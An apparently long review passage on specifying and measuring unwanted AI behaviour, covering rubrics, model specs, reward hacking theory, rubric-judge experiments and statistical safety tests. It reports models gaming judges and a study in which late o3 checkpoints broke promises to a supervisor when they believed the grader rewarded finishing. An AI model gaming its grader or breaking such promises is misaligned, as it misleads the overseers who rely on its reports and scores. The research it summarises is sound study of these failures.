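Here w is the weight of a criterion and s is the score a judging model gives the answer on that criterion. In the simplest version, s is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A negative weight turns a criterion into a penalty.

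Suppose a patient tells a chatbot that their blood sugar is 250 mg/dL after a large meal and asks how much extra insulin to take. The weights and the answer in this table are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Refers the patient to their prescribed correction rule or their clinic | +3 | Yes | 3 |
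| Uses plain language | +2 | No | 0 |
| Names a dose without knowing the patient's settings | −8 | Yes | −8 |
| **Total** | | | **0** |

If the model rewrites this answer in plain language, the total rises to 2. "Sorry, I can't help with that" also scores 2, because it is in plain language and meets no other criterion. Training would therefore reward a plain-language answer with a made-up dose as much as a refusal. Any penalty of more than 10 points would rank every answer that names a dose below every answer that doesn't.

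Choosing the −8 is the same problem as choosing λ. But a rubric is easier to correct than a cost model, because a doctor can see which line lowered the answer's score, while a cost model gives only a number, such as 0.80, with no explanation.

The judging model still has to decide what counts as a warning or as plain language. Shan and Shao note that a rubric's wording and format can change the scores, and that yes-or-no criteria are easy to add up but coarse. A slightly excessive dose loses the same 8 points as a fatal one. A model in training may also learn to meet the wording of a criterion without fulfilling its purpose.

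### Constitutions and model specs

A rubric can be specific to one prompt, while a constitution, in the sense AI developers use, is a set of principles for all prompts. Anthropic introduced constitutional training in 2022. A model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a principle and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model reads pairs of answers along with a principle and picks the answer that fits the principle better. The developers use these choices instead of human comparisons to train a preference model, then use reinforcement learning to train the model to produce answers that the preference model scores higher.

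OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that each rule has a level of authority. Hard rules, such as the one against helping someone make a bomb, apply whatever the user says. Defaults apply until somebody asks for something else, so a user who wants to be roasted can override the default against abuse. Short examples show where the rules draw the line. If a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, a good answer supplies the plan, and a bad one starts by asking for an ethical justification.

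OpenAI argues that even a very capable model needs more than the instruction "be helpful and safe", because intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs to make between values, and because so short a rule would give people no way to debate what a model should refuse. But the company also accepts that explicit rules will never capture everything that matters.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: being faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's own choices, and acting with care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company did so because models are taking more consequential actions and need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to act sensibly when their instructions don't cover a situation. In one of the new examples, described in Infobae's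 *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model that helps someone compare job offers may use a preference the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it says so and lets them correct it.

The revised Spec, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes two ways this kind of judgment can go wrong. A model that takes instructions only literally fails in cases nobody anticipated, and one that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgment with its own. In another new example, a user asks for chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should ask about the allergy rather than ignore it or silently act on it. Thezvi's main criticism is that many of the new examples teach little about hard cases because, unlike real dilemmas, they have obvious answers.

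Anthropic relies even more on judgment in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Anthropic sets a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, but generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules. It grants that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, but objects that they can't anticipate every situation and can teach a model unintended lessons. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't help the person, may learn to put protecting itself from blame ahead of the person it is talking to.

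### Testing a written specification

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for requests on which such documents give poor guidance. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and had language models write requests in which the two values in each pair conflict. In one, a user who is presenting to the board in 30 minutes asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will cut IT costs by 50%. They also added variants in which the user strongly favours one of the values, for a total of over 410,000 requests.

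Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the spread of these ratings measured the disagreement. In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

The researchers then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec of the time. Three judge models, each given the whole Spec, rated each answer. In the table, an answer fails if the majority rated it non-compliant or ambiguous.

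| Result | Random requests | Requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly |
|---|---|---|
| All five answers pass | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 5.1% |

The last row matters most for the quality of the Spec. If five very different answers all break it, perhaps no answer could have complied. Zhang and colleagues found such cases among requests that might have been legitimate research, where helping broke a safety rule and refusing broke the rule to assume good intentions.

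Sometimes the Spec was too loose instead. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun. Only some suggested other ways to stay safe, but the judges passed all five responses. Training on these verdicts would not favour the more useful answers.

The judges also disagreed with each other. Any two agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, whereas judges who failed answers at random, at the same average rate, would agree on about 52%. One parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 judged that the answer complied because it contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two well-established theories broke the rule on factual accuracy. If a developer uses verdicts like these as the reward, the choice of judge determines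 which interpretation of the rule the model is trained on.

Because the requests were designed to force a conflict, these percentages are a poor guide to everyday use. Disagreement between models is also only indirect evidence of a fault in the Spec. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) point out that models may disagree because they were trained differently, and that a contradiction causes no disagreement if every model resolves it the same way.

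Xie and colleagues therefore examined the August 2026 version of the text itself. They divided it into 405 rules, each with a condition under which it applies and the behaviour it requires. Two rules of equal authority are inconsistent if some situation meets both conditions but no answer can satisfy both requirements. This definition is a logical formula with terms in English. They kept the rules themselves in English because they expected a translation into logic to lose distinctions such as those between "may", "should" and "must".

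The researchers sorted the rules into 32 groups and had a language model, Claude Opus 5, search each group for conflicts five times. To report a conflict, the model had to describe a concrete situation, show that both rules applied, and explain why nothing else in the Spec resolved the conflict. It reported 13 conflicts, and human reviewers confirmed five. When the researchers stopped requiring this evidence, the model reported 221 conflicts, of which only three were real. When they gave it the whole Spec at once, it found none that survived review.

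In one confirmed case, a developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" because a program will read the output. One rule tells the model to return the translation without comment, and another tells it to point out false premises. Another confirmed case is less convincing. A mother who has put her child at risk asks the model to tell her she isn't a bad mom. One rule says the model "may" follow politeness norms to avoid worsening self-image problems, and another forbids flattery. A model that declines to flatter her breaks neither rule, since "may" only gives permission.

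Four or five contradictions among 405 rules are few enough that OpenAI can correct them one at a time. But this search can't find situations that no rule covers, and the number of those is unlimited.

### Incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers have long studied the same difficulty in contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, applies their work to AI. The parties to a contract can't specify the right action for every circumstance, because they can't foresee them all, and some terms would be too expensive to write or impossible for a court to verify. A reward function has gaps for similar reasons. Its designer writes it with certain situations in mind, but the system also optimises it in situations the designer didn't consider.

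Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. The reward doesn't mention vases, so when a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract also mentions only boxes would walk round the vase, because law and custom supplement contracts between people. Everyone understands that the job doesn't include breaking the employer's things, and a court would read that term into the contract if necessary. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that longer contracts won't solve the problem. They propose research on systems that can fill the gaps as people do, from a shared understanding of what is acceptable.

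This reply is much more plausible now than in 2018, because language models have learned a great deal about human norms from text. The order for pad thai is an incomplete contract, and a current model can probably infer the missing terms. But training may not make the model act on what it knows.

Shared understanding can fill a gap only where people agree. Most people agree about the vase and the allergy, but there is no unwritten term about home-school science that all parents would accept. When two parties to a contract disagree, a court hears both and gives reasons, and the loser can often appeal. A judging model's verdict, however, goes straight into the reward without the user hearing of it. OpenAI compares its Spec to a constitution that needs something like case law, with clarifications and rulings for unforeseen cases. That comparison seems right, but people can overrule a bad verdict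 only if someone notices it.

### What remains of the premise

Cost models, rubrics and constitutions still give the algorithm a function to increase or limit, as in the 2019 premise, but people no longer define the unwanted behaviour mathematically. They provide examples or written rules, and a model that nobody can fully inspect turns these into the function.

Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, write this step as a mapping M from rules in ordinary language to cost functions. M turns "Do not reveal private data" into a cost that a constrained algorithm can keep below a limit. But specifying M requires resolving everything that made privacy hard to define, including whether Bob may tell Charlie about Alice's divorce. Chua and colleagues tested their framework in a text-based navigation game with moving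 danger zones, where it is much clearer what counts as a violation.

Thomas and colleagues also let users label behaviour instead of writing a formula, but they measure unwanted behaviour directly from the doctor's own marks. A cost model predicts how people would have marked answers that nobody has read, so a limit on its average score applies only to those predictions. To find out how often the trained model gives answers that people consider unsafe, the developer has to show people a fresh sample of its answers and count how many they mark unsafe.

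## What training does to an imperfect specification

When a developer tests a cost model or a rubric on existing answers, it may classify nearly all of them as people would. Training then changes the answers. Suppose a cost model misclassifies one ordinary answer in a thousand, labelling it safe when it is unsafe. If answers of that kind also score highly for helpfulness, training will make them more common, and they may become most of what the chatbot writes. The cost model's accuracy would then have fallen from 99.9% to below 50%, although the model itself had not changed. Accuracy on past behaviour is therefore not enough for Premise 4, which requires that training against the function reduces the real behaviour.

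### When a proxy is safe to optimise

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked what properties a proxy needs so that training on it never backfires. They call a proxy and the true reward hackable if the proxy ranks some policy strictly above another that the true reward ranks strictly higher. If the pair is unhackable, no change of policy that raises the proxy can lower the true reward.

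"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen, the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy scores cleaning just the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth more to the owner.

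The first proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, then gets a higher proxy score than one that always cleans only the kitchen (0.5 against 0), even though the owner values the kitchen policy more (1 against 0.5). Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this result for Markov rewards in environments with finitely many states and actions, when the available policies include every small adjustment to some policy's action probabilities. Under these conditions, an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. The same is true when the available policies are limited to those that score close to the maximum, or to those that are nearly free of randomness.

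If there are finitely many policies and at least two of them behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. The insulin algorithm chose among 27 regions, so such proxies exist for it, but the theorem doesn't show that any particular formula is one of them.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is very strict. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy would neglect the dishes and solve climate change, but nobody needs to worry that training will find that policy. A hackable reward also won't necessarily be hacked. The theorem shows that a proxy alone can almost never guarantee safety, but not how often or how badly training goes wrong.

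### Leaving out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies objectives that omit some of what matters. In its example, a company's recommender system affects four things that matter equally: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the company trains the system on their sum. The table uses invented starting values and assumes that no value can fall below zero.

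| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. Total value rises at first, which would encourage anyone watching the early results, and then falls below where it started.

The loss is modest here because diversity and well-being stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, training eventually leaves people worse off than any level you name, whichever attributes the proxy includes. People must value every attribute, and raising any attribute must use up some of a limited resource. The proxy must omit at least one attribute, and training must push the proxy to its limit. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible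 or undesirable, which is typical when each further gain is worth less or uses more of the resource. An omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. In the insulin experiments, this problem was mild, and better protection against low glucose often came with more time above 180 mg/dL.

One remedy is to hold everything the proxy omits at its current level. The proxy then tracks total value exactly, but the engineer has to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. The other remedy is to revise the proxy as training goes on. In the example, an extra unit of revenue at the start uses about 2 of the 100 units of resource, and an extra unit of diversity uses about 14, so shifting resources from diversity to revenue raises total value. When all four values are 5, an extra unit of any of them uses about 10, and the company should stop shifting resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell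 proved that revising the proxy raises total value at every step, provided that the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the time between revisions. The person revising it must also know which attributes currently matter most. If the system may waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

### A proxy that works on ordinary behaviour

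Engineers usually choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want in the behaviour they have seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a chatbot before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

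Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times in ordinary traffic, where the two are correlated. When researchers trained simulated self-driving cars to raise average speed, the cars blocked the motorway's entrance ramps. Traffic on the motorway flowed freely, but drivers on the ramps never got onto it. Human drivers almost never park on a ramp, so the correlation in ordinary traffic did not reveal this problem.

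The remedy is to penalise the new policy for straying from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

where r is the correlation and both gains are in standard deviations of the reward under the base policy. The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the old one, and is 0 if they are identical. The new policy must never do anything that the base policy never does. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. With χ² = 4, the same proxy gain guarantees nothing, because the bound is negative.

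The researchers tested the remedy on a simulated insulin pump, among other systems. The true reward measured the patient's health, while the proxy prioritized saving money on insulin.

| Pump policy | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, penalty for unusual actions | −73.4 |
| Trained on the proxy, χ² penalty for unusual situations and actions | −47.6 |
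| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

The third row uses the type of penalty that is standard in training chatbots, and it did not help the patient. A policy can give slightly less insulin each time, so that every dose looks normal while the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range. Penalising unusual glucose levels prevents this. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single reply, but they can have different effects when a model acts over many steps.

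The table shows each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers could identify because they had the true reward. A real engineer doesn't have it, and the best strength according to the theorem depends on r, which is also unknown. The remedy also requires an acceptable base policy, since staying close to the old pump settings would be dangerous if those settings were dangerous themselves.

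### Judges that give credit too easily

Rubrics offer a good test of this theory, because stronger judges can apply the same criteria as the judge used in training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. They trained on each set twice, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models from different companies regraded the answers but had no influence on the training.

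Before training, the weak judge agreed with the majority of this panel on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% of both. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three panel members.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
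| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

In the medical run with the weak judge, the training judge's scores kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. By the end, about two-thirds of the apparent new progress was credit that no panel member would have given. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in medicine. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

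The wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them; for example, it warned about low blood sugar without saying what to do about it. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied. In the rest, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required point. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake, about one-seventh as often.

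The two judges differ in many ways, so these runs don't prove that the judge's errors caused the decline. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to proving this by deliberately adding an error to the judge's score, a bonus for answers with some irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. In all six, it did worse on a test of the skill being trained than a model trained without the bonus, and in four it did worse than the untrained model.

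The model began to exploit a planted preference sooner when the preferred feature already tended to appear in good answers. In the instruction-following task, it began to exploit the favoured words at about step 116 and self-praise only at about step 478. This is a problem when choosing a proxy, because features that correlate with quality look like good proxies.

### Rubrics that leave out what to avoid

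A judge that applies a rubric perfectly can still reward bad answers if the rubric is incomplete. To separate this problem from errors in applying the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from before and after the medical training that used the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% without it.

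The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers had become much longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the weight was for things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and a model can meet many of these criteria just by writing more. Less than 9% was for avoiding something or for being correct when checked. During training, the share of the first kind of criteria that the answers met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of the second kind fell from 52% to 50%.

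The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and each configuration had only one training run. The panel's judgment without a rubric is also a proxy. The panel may favour short answers more than patients do, and no patients or doctors compared these answers. But the fall in factual correctness is hard to attribute to the panel's preferences.

### Learning what the grader rewards

So far, the trained model has picked up particular tricks, such as adding headings. A capable model could learn, more generally, to work out what the grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looks for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

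Ordinary tests can't distinguish a model that follows the grader from one that does what its developers want, because both behave alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing. The researchers changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, which described the grader as rewarding task completion and OpenAI's leaders as preferring honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then did a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

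| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version was honest 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a developer who tested it under that belief would have been reassured. The researchers also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the models' tendency to side with the grader against users or developers grew during the run, though the trend was clearer in some tests than in others. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader.

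Rewarding the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for cheating on tests made it much more responsive to the grader's supposed preference. Before this training, switching that preference changed how often the model chose the matching behaviour by 33 percentage points on average. After it, the change was 86 points.

When a model learns the wrong goal, engineers usually make its training more varied. For the agent that ran to the right instead of collecting the coin, they can put the coin somewhere else. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this would work for a model that predicts what the grader will reward. If it predicts correctly, it earns full reward wherever the coin is, so training has nothing to correct. Penalising bad behaviour may only teach the model what this grader penalises. These results come from a limited set of tasks and only two models, one of them tested in unreleased versions without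 safety training, so they don't show how common the problem is in finished products.

### What the remedies achieve

Replacing the weak judge with the strong one prevented most of the wrongly given credit. It also reduced the fall in overall quality, as rated without a rubric, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Quality still fell in both fields because a better judge can't apply a criterion that isn't in the rubric. Stronger judges are also expensive to use in training, which needs a verdict on every answer. In one pair of judges that researchers used in 2026, the stronger one cost at least 20 times as much as the weaker one.

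**Early stopping.** *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) followed a model with 8 billion adjustable numbers through medical training. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The developer should have stopped training then, but couldn't have known that from the training judge's score.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop training that needs no second judge. They put the rubric into the model's instructions, collect its answers, and calculate the probability of the same model giving those answers without the rubric. As the model learns to follow the rubric unprompted, the probabilities with and without it converge, and they propose stopping when the convergence ends. In all four main runs, this signal and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other. But the panel's score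 was based on the same rubric, so the signal probably can't detect a problem the rubric omits.

Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried Rubric Dropout, which removes a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. Opening every answer with a bulleted summary might satisfy "well-organized" on any question, but it earns reward less reliably if that criterion is often removed. All answers to the same question are scored on the same criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair.

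Training with half the rubric's criteria removed (dropout) slowed the decline in the 8-billion-parameter model's scores but did not stop it. Late in training, the stronger judge's average score for the model on a science test was 57.4% with dropout and 50.4% with the full rubric. On a medical test, the scores were 30.1% and 28.2%. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. The peaks were about equal, so a developer who could stop training at the right moment would gain little from dropout. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad ones did worse than no remedy, perhaps because it concentrated training on the criteria the model was learning to exploit.

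*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RubricArmor, a method that looks for omissions in a rubric before training begins. One language model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, a second confirms that the answer is bad, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. This cycle repeats up to seven times. For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France would give full marks to an answer that names Paris and then places it in Asia.

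The revised rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a language model wrote in one go. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing out a bad answer. Models trained on the revised rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons with other methods. The researchers didn't measure reward hacking directly, but the advantage held after they corrected for length and style, which suggests that it didn't come from padded answers.

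If a learned reward favours an irrelevant feature such as length, an engineer who can measure that feature can subtract it from the reward. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) search preference data for features that distinguish the preferred answers, and let a person decide which ones the model shouldn't learn. To test this, they altered about 5% of the training data to teach a model traits such as overconfidence. Subtracting a score for the trait from the reward made the trait substantially weaker, though the size of the effect varied between traits. Someone still has to recognise the feature as unwanted and choose how much to subtract.

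**Revising between rounds.** A developer can also train for a while, look at the results and correct the specification, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a theorem for one such method. When its conditions hold, the best policy for the repaired reward scores at least as high on the true reward as the policy the developer started from. The risk with repeated revision is that models and their evaluators can adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) find in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Fresh judgments from people who had no part in the training are a sensible precaution.

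### Prohibitions and goals

The 2019 premise is about behaviour to avoid, and a prohibition has one advantage over a goal. Training towards a goal pushes a score as high as it will go, and a proxy is least reliable at extreme scores. A constraint only requires g to stay at or below zero, so training gains nothing by lowering g further once it reaches zero.

A prohibition is easier to enforce through training when the system records the forbidden act exactly and always has an acceptable alternative. The rule "Never give more than 15 units of insulin in any four hours" meets both conditions, because the pump counts every unit it delivers and can always deliver less.

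The advantage shrinks when a judge or a formula has to recognise the act. Training still raises the objective, and the highest-scoring outputs may break the rule in a way the measure misses. Suppose a chatbot must not recommend insulin doses, and a filter looks for a number followed by "units". The filter might catch nearly every dose in past conversations. But if users reward specific advice, training may favour "a dozen clicks of the pen", which the filter misses. Laidlaw and colleagues point out more generally that constraints can stop a system from misbehaving under a flawed reward, but shift the difficulty to specifying the constraints.

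Broad prohibitions are the hardest to specify. As Mahmoud and colleagues observe, a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could be misleading, bloated or subtly false. For these prohibitions, a goal may be the better specification. A judge can check "every claim about the drug matches its official leaflet" claim by claim, but can't check "don't mislead the patient" that way. An answer could still pass the leaflet check and mislead the patient by leaving out the one side effect that matters to them.

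## What a statistical guarantee covers

Even if the measure of unwanted behaviour is accurate and the system hasn't learned to score well on it while still misbehaving, the developer knows only how the system behaved in tested cases. The developer has to infer from these how it will behave in use. Premise 3 requires enough data for that inference, and Premise 4 requires the result to keep holding after release.

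### How many tests a low failure rate takes

If a system misbehaves in a fraction p of cases, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below one in 1,000, the developer needs enough passed tests, with no failures, that a system failing at exactly that rate would do as well at most 5% of the time. Solving 0.999ⁿ = 0.05 and rounding up gives 2,995 tests. As a rule of thumb, n tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

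| Limit to show at 95% confidence | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed with Hoeffding's inequality if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | About 15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 1.5 million |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 1.5 trillion |

Hoeffding's inequality also covers scores that aren't simply pass or fail, but it requires far more tests because its margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of tests. Making the margin one-tenth as wide takes 100 times as many tests.

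A system has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One that misbehaves once in 2,000 cases is within a limit of one in 1,000, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 tests without a failure. If the developer decides beforehand to allow one failure, the test needs about 4,740 cases, and this system's chance of passing rises only to 31%.

The number of prompts in a test determines which claims it can support. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works this out for AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts. A clean result, meaning no harmful responses to any of the 520 prompts, is good evidence that a model's harm rate is below 1%. But it hardly distinguishes a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000, because a model with the higher rate would get a clean result 59% of the time and a model with the lower rate 77%. According to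 Kaur, halving the harm rate is the improvement that safety reports most often claim.

A skilled attack can provide much more evidence per test. Suppose a team of testers can provoke harm from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If two independent attempts on a model both fail, the odds that it is unsafe fall by a factor of 81. These rates are hypothetical. To measure real ones, the team would need models that it already knew to be unsafe or acceptable.

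All these figures assume independent tests, so ten rewordings of the same question may count for little more than one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a two-step task. An AI agent succeeds at each step in 1% of fresh attempts. If the attempts are independent, it has a one in 10,000 chance of completing both steps in two attempts. But if some hidden condition decides the outcome of all the attempts together, the chance is one in 100. Testing each step separately from a fresh start would give the same results in both cases.

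The guarantee also depends on how many attempts the agent makes in use. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an agent that has failed all ten tests at each of the four stages of a dangerous task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results give 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that claim for only 10 attempts.

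A language model may answer billions of queries a day, so even a failure rate of one in a million would mean thousands of failures a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate such rates with fewer samples. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to create a version that gives harmful answers more often. They sample from this version and weight each answer to correct for the difference, so an answer it gives 1,000 times as often as the original model counts as one-thousandth of an answer.

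Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities to forecast the worst cases among many more queries. Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. But such a forecast can be far too low if the test set lacks a rare kind of query. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports an experiment on real user prompts marked as toxic. For all eleven language models, the forecast underestimated the chance that an answer would open with an offensive word.

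### A safety test for a chatbot

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* introduces HC-RLHF, which puts a chatbot through the Seldonian safety test. Like Safe RLHF, it uses a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The developer sets some prompts aside for the test, then trains the chatbot on the others to be as helpful as possible while meeting the condition

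average cost + K × standard deviation of the costs ≤ τ

where τ (tau) is the highest average cost the developer will accept. The K term makes the condition deliberately pessimistic. In the experiments, it added twice the expected margin of the final test plus four times the margin of error for a training batch. A model that meets this condition will probably pass the test.

Next, the trained chatbot answers the prompts the developer set aside, and the cost model scores the answers. A t-test turns the scores into an upper bound on the true average cost. Suppose τ is 0, δ is 0.1, and 4,000 answers have an average cost of −0.5 with a standard deviation of 10. The margin is 0.2, so the bound is −0.3 and the algorithm returns the model. If the average were −0.1, the bound would be +0.1 and the algorithm would return No Solution Found.

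The theorem guarantees a probability of at most δ that the algorithm returns a model whose true average cost is above τ. The algorithm returns a model only if it calculates an upper bound on the average cost that is no higher than τ. If the true average is above τ, that bound must be below the true average, which happens with probability at most δ for a valid bound. This holds however training chose the model, because the test prompts weren't used to choose it. The bound comes from a t-test, so it is only approximate, though it is usually close for 4,000 answers unless a few costs are extreme.

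To check the guarantee, the researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters 30 times, each time on 1,000 prompts resampled from the same data. With τ = 0 and δ = 0.1, none of the 30 models exceeded the limit on a large set of new prompts. An algorithm that failed 10% of the time would produce this result in only about 4% of experiments, so 30 trials are just enough to support the guarantee, if we treat them as independent. However, every model also passed its safety test, so these trials don't show what the test adds to the pessimistic training.

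Another experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on a 3-billion-parameter model, at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF failed to meet −9 and −12. The researchers ran each method only once per limit, so this is weak evidence about how often either would fail.

The theorem bounds only the average of the cost model's scores, not harm itself. The limit is zero, but zero has no fixed meaning because HC-RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons alone, without the safe and unsafe labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF. An average cost below zero therefore doesn't establish that people would call the answers safe. Some evidence about harm comes from a test that didn't rely on the cost model, in which an OpenAI model compared answers to 100 new prompts. It found HC-RLHF's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29.

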